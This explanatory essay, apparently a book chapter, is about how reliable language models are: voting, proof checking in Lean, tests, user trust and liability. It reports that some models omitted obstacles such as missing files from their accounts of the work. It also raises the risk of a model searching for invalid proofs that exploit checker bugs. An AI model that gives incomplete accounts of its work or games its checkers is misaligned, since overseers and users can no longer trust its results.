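An agent's failure does less damage if the agent reports it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it said that both models were worse at this than GPT-6 Astra in two of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated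 workplace tasks.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to rank twelve shops by sales, and the file for one shop is missing. If the agent says so, the manager can find the file. If it ranks the other eleven without mentioning the missing file, the manager may never notice that a shop is absent, and might even close the one that came last. This is a silent failure. Every number in the report could be correct, so rereading it wouldn't reveal the omission.

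Many tests would also miss such a failure if they graded only the finished document. Some testers have started to check more closely. In its version of a legal test by the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis compares each document with the task's sources and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion. That should catch an invented court case, but an omission is harder to catch unless the graders know what the agent came across while working.

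### People on the same questions

People fail as well, and few tests compare them fairly with models. In GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks from 44 occupations, judges compare pairs of results without knowing who or what produced them. Artificial Analysis (2026) sets human performance at 1,000 points on a scale like chess ratings, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818. On a standard chess scale, that lead would mean winning about 99% of comparisons with human work. However, the judges are language models, and they pick the better result rather than count errors.

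GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, allows a more direct comparison of models with people. Artificial Analysis gives an accuracy of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% in a test by the company Vals AI. Its error rate was therefore about 7%, compared with about 35% for the experts.

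The comparison favours the model somewhat. The questions have been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data. The test's makers also chose questions that people from other fields tended to get wrong, so the 34% is worse than it would be on ordinary questions. Even so, the gap between Fable 5 and the experts is too large to dismiss, and a person with a graduate-level chemistry question would usually do better asking the model than asking a randomly chosen chemist.

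Fable 5 refused many of the questions under Anthropic's protective policies, and Vals AI passed those questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Counting refusals as failures lowers Fable 5's score to 55.56%, below the experts' score.

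## Can a dependable product be built on a model that sometimes errs?

A product can fail less often than its parts. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given at the California Institute of Technology in 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could give accurate results even though any of its components might malfunction. Computers at the time still ran on vacuum tubes that regularly burned out.

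His basic method feeds the same input to three copies of a machine and accepts the result that at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong with probability *η*, and the errors are independent, the chance that two or more copies are wrong is

3*η*² − 2*η*³

If three copies of a system are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong 2.8% of the time. With language models, a majority vote gives a wrong answer at most that often, because two wrong answers may differ from each other and then don't form a majority.

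The part that counts the votes can fail too. If it reports the wrong result 1% of the time, the overall error rate rises from 2.8% to about 3.7%. Von Neumann showed that if this part fails at least one time in six, the result of a long chain of such votes is no better than a coin toss.

Computer networks recover lost data by resending it. A sender divides a file into numbered packets, and the receiver confirms each one that arrives intact. If no confirmation comes, the sender sends the packet again. On a line that loses 1% of packets at random, four attempts in a row fail for about one packet in 100 million. Software can detect a missing packet from the gap in the numbering, whatever the packet contained.

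Redundancy works if errors are independent, because the correct copies can outvote a wrong one, or if errors are detectable, because the system can try again. A language model's wrong answer may not be detectable, because it looks complete, and may not be independent, because a second attempt may repeat it.

Suppose each of three answers is still wrong 10% of the time, but half of that 10% comes from errors all three share. On 5% of questions, the vote is unanimous and wrong. On the other 95%, each answer is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time, which produces a wrong majority on about 0.8% of them. The total error rate is about 5.8%, roughly twice the rate for independent errors, and adding more votes hardly lowers it.

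| Answers in the vote | Wrong majority if all errors are independent | Wrong majority if half of the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

### Models that agree on a wrong answer

Language models make many of the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

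Including weaker models doesn't fully explain why the vote did so badly. If errors were independent, the majority of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but a reliable way of recognising the right answer could still improve accuracy a lot.

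Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong, so voting among models could become less useful as they improve.

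*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All of the models got six of the questions wrong, and GPT-4.1 and Claude gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence. The sample is small, and at least one of the overlaps was within the range expected by chance. Some shared "errors" may also come from faulty questions, since every good model will disagree with a wrong answer key.

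Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness, since a misconception that it repeats every time wins the vote.

### Sources, calculators and fixed formats

Many products use a retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. This can supply facts that the model never learned, such as yesterday's news. But the search may miss the right passage, the passage it finds may be inaccurate, or the model may misreport it. The assistants in the BBC's test still made factual errors when they had access to its website.

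A model can also pass arithmetic to a calculator or a question about stock levels to a database. It writes the request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and inserts the result into the model's text. This removes errors only from the step the tool performs. Suppose a model that adds up invoices misreads a figure in 2% of cases and makes an arithmetic mistake in 5%. A calculator cuts the total error rate from about 7% to 2%, but it can't correct the figures the model misreads.

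Developers often restrict the format of a model's output so that another program can read it. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the format, so a date field always contains a date, though it can still be the wrong date. Forcing the format may also hide a sign of faulty reasoning. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) found in preliminary experiments for *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that replies in the wrong format were also more likely to contain wrong reasoning, so they discarded those replies instead of repairing them.

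### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used this rule in an experiment with Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models working alone had managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. Six disks take 63 moves, but 20 disks take 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575.

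The researchers asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for only one move per request. They gave it the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

The paper's formula shows why a lead of three was enough. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

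1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With one error in 1,000 answers and no voting, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is effectively zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

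The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move, although errors in individual votes were not fully independent. If they had been, only one or two steps would have been expected to get wrong answers in both of the first two votes. More did, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. A reply's chance of being wrong rose to around 10% once it passed about 700 tokens. Discarding long and badly formatted replies reduced the number of steps on which both votes were wrong.

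This is strong evidence that voting can remove mistakes in following clear instructions, which seem to vary much more between attempts than misconceptions about Colombian law. But the experiment was unusually favourable to voting. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and each step had one right move, so the system could count identical answers. That would be harder with sales reports, since two good ones are unlikely to match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues concede that a program could solve the puzzle without a language model, but they wanted to test whether models could carry out a long task, and they showed that models could.

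### From human reviewers to proof checkers

Voting is unnecessary if a person or a program can recognise a right answer. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof, and they also wrote a paper explaining it.

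That kind of review is slow, and few people are qualified to do it. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

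Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write both a theorem and its proof. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step against the rules of logic. People used to write these proofs by hand. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years with older software. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

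A model that usually fails can still be useful if a program can reliably check its answers. Suppose only 5% of its attempts at a proof are valid. If the attempts are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 will pass the check. Without the checker, somebody would have to find the roughly five valid proofs among 95 invalid ones that might look just as convincing. If all 100 attempts fail, the user gets no proof but knows that the attempts failed. The model's error rate affects how long the work takes and whether it succeeds, but the checker keeps invalid proofs from reaching the user.

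This method has produced some of the most important mathematical results of the year. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, also with a Lean proof. Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to verify a result before they announce it. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Buckmaster held back a result for this reason.

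### Bugs in the checker

Von Neumann's warning about the part that counts the votes applies to Lean too, because its kernel is software and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Lean accepted the disproof because it exploited a missing check in the kernel.

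The disproof also passed a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, a separate checker written by another programmer in a different language. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the disproof happened to exploit both. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, reports that its developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report. He argues that a second checker is still worthwhile, since a false proof needs a separate bug in each to pass both.

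Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less impressed by independent checkers, because he knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had let through. He compares running one to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken as well. He's right about the track record, but nanoda's bug had been public and fixed for a week, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the disproof. De Moura's argument holds as long as users update both programs.

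The more serious worry is that a capable model could search for an invalid proof that several checkers accept, even if their bugs would rarely coincide by accident. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

Lean's developers have responded by adding checkers that are unlikely to share bugs. Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote one called con-leche, along with a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors, so Breitner also had AI translate it into the programming language Rust. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) argues that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in the Rust tools. Mathematicians used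 con-leche when they rushed to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Did it prove the right thing?

Even a perfect proof checker can't tell whether the theorem in the code is the one its author meant. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

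That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, any statement about "every even prime greater than 2" is true because there are no such primes.

A person can spot such mistakes by reading a short statement, but some statements are long. The Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones.

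The code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covers the full conjecture, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

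The disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture shows that a partial check may be enough to verify a claim. Lean accepted a proof that one "exotic" sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also claim that infinitely many exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the Lean proof does not cover this broader claim.

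A tool called Comparator makes the remaining human work easier. Somebody writes the theorem in a separate file, and the tool certifies that the proof establishes exactly that statement. One such check covered the unit-distance result, which outside mathematicians had already read. Its description on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, says that the outcome doesn't depend on trusting any of the proof's own code. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) concludes that people can then concentrate on whether the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

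Lean's check of a proof doesn't cover a written explanation of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two versions of an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a problem even harder than deciding whether a program will ever finish. Like the theorem that hallucination is inevitable, this result doesn't show how often translation goes wrong in practice. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it separately.

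### Software written by a model

A model can also write conventional software, which then runs without the model. Someone who wants to solve Towers of Hanoi could ask a model for a program instead of a million moves. The program needs about ten lines, and if it's right, it will produce the right moves every time. The model has one opportunity to make a mistake instead of 1,048,575. But the program will repeat any mistake for every user, as the Pentium did with its bad divisions.

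Programmers look for such mistakes by running tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Suppose a model writes a program that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year. Tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 all pass. But the program wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year, because a century year is a leap year only if it's divisible by 400. If the same model writes the tests, it may repeat the mistake and write a test that treats 2100 as a leap year. The program then passes that test because both contain the same error.

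A proof can cover far more cases than any set of tests. In early 2026, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean. The new version passed the tests, and the AI then proved that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original. In March, de Moura described the proof as covering every possible input. The theorem in his May slides, *Lean* (2026), covers only inputs smaller than 1 GiB, about a billion bytes.

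The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it. Ordinary tests would catch that at once, so it makes sense to use both tests and proof.

Reliable code isn't necessarily useful. A test can show that a feature works, but not that anybody wanted it. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, and that these companies release software moderately faster. He finds it unclear whether their users are better off.

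### Tasks without a checker

The methods that work best need a specification, and many tasks don't have one. A program can check a proof, but experts may disagree about whether a research plan is any good, and may not find out for years.

AI is likely to do better on tasks whose results a program can check. The program can score millions of attempts during training without a human grader, and it can discard failed outputs when people use the model. Open-ended tasks have no such checker. Human reviewers can partly fill in, but the errors that remain tend to be the ones that look right to them.

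The difference may not be permanent. Narayanan reports that AI agents still show limits in creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but he thinks they may soon overcome these. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) similarly argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in its capabilities will.

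Many tasks are partly checkable, including the summary that Illingworth asked for. A short program could look up every number in a summary and reject any that doesn't appear in the paper. It would have caught the 27%. It would also reject a correct "50%" if the paper reported only that 12 of 24 people agreed, and it would miss a genuine figure attached to the wrong finding or a correlation presented as a cause. A company could use such a program to promise summaries without invented numbers, but it would need more than this to promise accurate ones.

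## What do people expect of language models, and do they check them?

If a company can't check every summary automatically, its users have to do the rest of the checking. Most users seem to know that language models make mistakes. When Anthropic asked its customers what worried them about AI, they mentioned unreliability most often.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports on interviews from one week in December 2025. The company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude that asked set questions and followed up on the answers. It interviewed 80,508 people from 159 countries in 70 languages, and Claude also sorted their answers into categories. Unreliability was the most common concern at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. This category included hallucinations, fake citations, and answers that take so long to check that they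 save no time. One employee in Brazil said they had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong.

Anthropic also searched the full interviews for comments about making decisions. 37% of people complained that unreliable answers got in the way of good decisions, while 22% said AI helped them decide. About four in five of those who complained had seen the problem themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had seen it themselves, but lawyers also reported the most benefit to their decisions.

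These people had found Claude useful enough to keep using it and volunteered to be interviewed by it, so they don't represent the public. Anyone who gave up on chatbots because of errors probably didn't take part. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which may have affected the answers, and a model classified the concerns each person raised. Unreliability's first place depends partly on how Anthropic drew its categories. Anthropic counted loss of autonomy (21.9%) and loss of thinking skills (16.3%) separately, and combined they might have ranked above unreliability.

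The figure is much higher in a random sample of the British public. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026, and 74% saw inaccurate information as a risk of AI, making it the most common concern (DSIT, 2026). One reason for the difference is that these adults chose risks from a list, whereas Anthropic's interviewees had to think of their own. The survey also found that 59% had used generative AI in the past three months, so at least 33% must have both used it and seen inaccurate information as a risk.

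### How many people check?

Americans show the same mixture of use and distrust. About half of the 5,119 US adults surveyed for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* use chatbots, and six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, reported by AI Directory (2026), only 21% trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time.

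Surveys about checking AI answers are less consistent, partly because they ask different people different questions. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people in six countries how often they click the links in AI search answers. The security company F-Secure (2026) asked chatbot users how often they check answers. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked Americans whether they compare AI answers with another source.

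| Survey | Who the percentages cover | Regularly check or click | Rarely or never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, June–July 2025 | People who had seen an AI search answer in the past week | 33% | 28% |
| F-Secure, April 2026 | Chatbot users | 30% | 36% |
| Washington AI Network, May 2026 | US adults, apparently including people who have never used a chatbot | 33% | 20% |

The last row probably understates how much users check, because a third of the Americans in that survey had never used a chatbot. If the percentages include them, about half of users check always or most of the time, and about 30% rarely or never do.

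The survey's announcement also stresses that a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Among people who use AI several times a day, the figure was 58%. This is a weak measure of carelessness, because someone who asks 20 questions a week and checks 80% of the answers will almost certainly leave at least one unchecked. Daily users were more likely than other people to say they always check (34%, compared with 15% of all adults).

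Click percentages can mislead in the same way. According to The Decoder, only 4% of people in 27 markets often or always click from a chatbot to the original source of a news story. That is a share of everyone surveyed, most of whom don't get news from chatbots. The Global Investigative Journalism Network, citing the same report, says 42% of chatbot users regularly click through. About 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is roughly 4%, so the two figures agree.

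People who click the links in an AI search answer are not always checking it. In the Reuters Institute survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers regularly clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to catch errors, we would expect those who distrusted the answers to click more. Those who trusted the answers may have wanted to read more, or they may have come to trust them because the sources had matched. Among chatbot users who click through to news sources, 44% say they do it to verify facts.

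All of these figures are self-reported, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. Even so, it seems safe to conclude that people who say they don't fully trust AI leave many of its answers unchecked.

The polls measure people's opinions of AI in general, but users decide whether to believe each answer individually. Someone can therefore think that chatbots are often wrong and still see nothing wrong with the answer on the screen.

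### Where the expectation comes from

In *LLMs are a 400-year-long confidence trick*, Tom Renner traces people's trust in machines to the first mechanical calculators. Renner thinks AI companies now exploit this trust, along with people's fear of being left behind and their liking for flattery.

The calculator earned its reputation, so people weren't foolish to trust it. Four hundred years is an exaggeration, though, since most people didn't own a calculator until the 1970s or later. The argument also fits poorly with the polls, in which most people say they trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. One reader replied to Renner that people believe other people without checking, too. Another thought that the machine's reputation only partly explained people's trust, and that the confident language explained the rest.

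Psychologists studied trust in machines long before chatbots. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, which makes its errors stand out. In experiments published in 2003 as *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, they asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with advice from a computer program. The students at first considered the program trustworthy. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who were given the explanation relied on the program more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

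Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called a similar reaction "algorithm aversion". In five studies, people watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own payment would depend on the model's next forecasts or on a person's. People who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

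Later work with generative AI supports part of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each person watched it attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid the most they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. This rule gives people a reason to bid exactly what they think a try is worth.

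| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by 50 cents. People bid less after seeing more errors, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted, but the bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Participants underpaid most for the tool that worked best. Some of their caution was reasonable, because they had to write the instructions themselves and the new diagrams might have been harder. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person more easily.

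The researchers had also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference small enough to be chance. Errors on simple tasks may therefore annoy people less than Illingworth's experience might suggest, at least when people can see the errors clearly.

In all of these experiments, the researchers told people when the machine was wrong or let them see it. A user who believes a figure that a chatbot invented has seen no error and so has no reason to lose trust. Algorithm aversion may therefore affect people who catch a chatbot's mistakes more than people who are misled by them.

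### Judging an answer by how it reads

Users who don't look an answer up have to judge it from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They gave 301 people 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers and explanations. Some questions were multiple choice, on subjects such as physics, and others were trivia. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then calculated the model's own confidence from its token probabilities, which users don't normally see, and compared it with the participants' estimates.

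On the multiple-choice questions, people thought the models were more accurate than they were. This was partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Someone used to better results from a chatbot would naturally guess too high.

People also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, and the choice of questions doesn't explain this so easily. They rated a right answer above a wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time, little better than guessing. The models' own confidence distinguished right from wrong about 75% to 78% of the time. So that confidence contained useful information about the models' errors, but the explanations mostly didn't convey it.

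A second experiment varied the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, one of the models, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was about the same with long explanations (54%) as with none (57%).

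Wording also had a strong effect. People trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one and couldn't look it up, as they could have outside an experiment.

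The models in that study are now old. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a related task, though with only 28 participants and another old model, GPT-4. People predicted how the model would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Neither study shows how well people judge the models of late 2026, but both suggest that an explanation can be persuasive without being informative, and better models won't necessarily change that.

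Users also seem to notice that they can't trace where an answer came from. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people try to make language models hallucinate and then rate the models on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy, but only 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. Nobody checked whether the answers were true, so these ratings are impressions, though reasonable ones given how little a reader can tell from the text.

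### Guessing what else a model can do

Users also have to decide what to ask a model. Most people don't test it on hundreds of questions first, so they generalise from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants estimated how likely a model was to get one question right, then saw its answer to a different question and could change their estimate.

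For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that did affect people's estimates and trained a program to predict when this would happen. The program predicted a 46% chance that a person would change their estimate after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one.

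That looks like algorithm aversion, but it can also be reasonable, because someone who expects a model to be right nine times in ten learns much more from a wrong answer than from another right one.

Generalising from one task to another works better with people than with language models, because people's skills tend to go together. When Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending, people became more confident that it could do a short piece of arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

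A more capable model can serve its user worse. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. The user of the first model soon learns to ask it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The user of the second sees it succeed at advanced calculus and trusts it with everything. If that user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

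To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's performance. For a single question, the score is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the person's belief that it will be right. *α* sets how much it matters that the person doubts a wrong answer. It works like the penalty for wrong answers in Kalai and colleagues' tests. An *α* of 1 suits a user who relies on the model when they are more than 50% confident in it, and an *α* of 99 suits one who requires 99% confidence.

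GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at 50% (0.569) but the worst at 99% (0.379), below even the small model Alpaca (0.392). People were too confident in GPT-4 on the questions it got wrong, and this mattered more as mistakes became more serious. But the gap at 99% is small, and the beliefs in this part of the study came from the trained program, not directly from people. The result also depends on the assumption that users judge a model from a single answer. Someone who has used the same model for months should judge it better, until the provider changes it.

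### Do people demand more of machines than of humans?

The clearest evidence that people hold machines to a stricter standard comes from self-driving cars. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of risk on the road, with some judging human-driven cars and others self-driving cars. For the same share of people to tolerate them, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. On American roads, that would mean roughly 8,000 to 10,000 deaths a year instead of 39,000.

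People may have reasons besides prejudice against machines for wanting self-driving cars to be safer than the average driver. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people and found that the demand came partly from algorithm aversion and partly from most people's belief that they drive better than average. Drivers who believe this, often wrongly, would expect to be less safe in a car that is only as good as the average driver, so they would want a safer one.

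People can also be strict about errors that a human might easily make. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system that looks for people near railway tracks. They gave it about 95 points when it found everyone, but about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. A large deduction makes sense because a missed person could die, and the ratings don't show whether a human observer would have lost fewer points.

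When a person and an AI system work together, people may blame the person more than the AI. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) asked people to judge a human expert, an AI system, and the two as a team. When the expert made an error, trust in the expert fell, but trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers didn't test whether the two effects differed, so this is only weak evidence that the expert took more of the blame.

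The result for cars doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because a passenger can't check a self-driving car's decision before the car acts on it, and a mistake can kill someone. A chatbot user can usually check an answer first, and most mistakes do much less harm. People say they trust chatbots less than human experts. In a Washington AI Network survey of Americans, 63% trusted doctors more than AI and 16% trusted AI more, but 28% had asked a chatbot about a symptom or medicine in the past week. Many people seem to hold machines to a high standard in principle but accept a lower one when the machine is free and available at any hour.

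### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

AI companies try to correct expectations with notices such as the one under ChatGPT's text box. Whatever its legal effect, that notice is accurate, but it doesn't identify which information is likely to be wrong.

The warning is the same under every answer, so it can lower people's trust in general but can't help them tell a right answer from a wrong one. It is like a forecast that gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning. One reader of Renner's essay similarly complained that people may have read the warning without understanding how the models go wrong.

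In F-Secure's survey, 89.5% of respondents said that checking answers was fully or mostly their responsibility, but only 29.9% checked regularly. F-Secure sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that people are careless online. If the figures are roughly right, a notice telling users to check mostly repeats what they already believe. They skip the check because it takes effort and the answer looks fine.

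None of the experiments above tested the notice. A direct test would show people the same answers with and without the notice and count how often they opened a source. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which "I am not sure" made people less confident in a particular answer. That warning was useful because it varied from answer to answer. Dzindolet's experiments suggest that a general explanation of errors could even make people rely on a program more, since her students relied more on an unreliable program once they knew why it might fail.

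Making answers easier to check may work better than reminding people to check them. In their review of earlier research, Müller and colleagues report that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made answers easier to check, but not when they merely looked authoritative. Making people think before they accepted an answer also helped. A link to a source can make an answer easier to check or merely make it look authoritative, because a product can display a citation far more easily than a reader can verify it.

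The notice applied equally to the correct parts of Illingworth's summary and the invented 27%. If Claude had been required to link every finding to a sentence in the paper, a reader who had never seen the study could have clicked on the 27% and found nothing to support it.

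## What does the law entitle users to expect?

A false answer from a language model may waste only a few minutes if the reader looks for its source and finds there isn't one, but someone who acts on it may lose money or get hurt, and may want compensation. Whether they get it depends partly on whether the legal test that applies is about the product or about how its maker behaved.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, and the user ends up in hospital.

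| Area of law | The test | What the court judges |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Was the chatbot as safe as people are entitled to expect? | The product |
| Consumer contract | Was it of satisfactory quality (UK), or did it conform to the contract (EU)? | The product, compared with its description and what a buyer could reasonably expect |
| Negligence | Did the company take reasonable care to avoid the harm? | The company's conduct |

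If a company tested its chatbot thoroughly and took every sensible precaution, a negligence claim against it would probably fail. A product liability claim might still succeed, because the user wouldn't have to prove the company was at fault.

Under each of these tests, a judge decides what people in general can fairly count on, and doesn't rely only on what the user expected. So a survey showing that most users expect a chatbot to be right wouldn't settle the matter.

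### Europe's new product liability law

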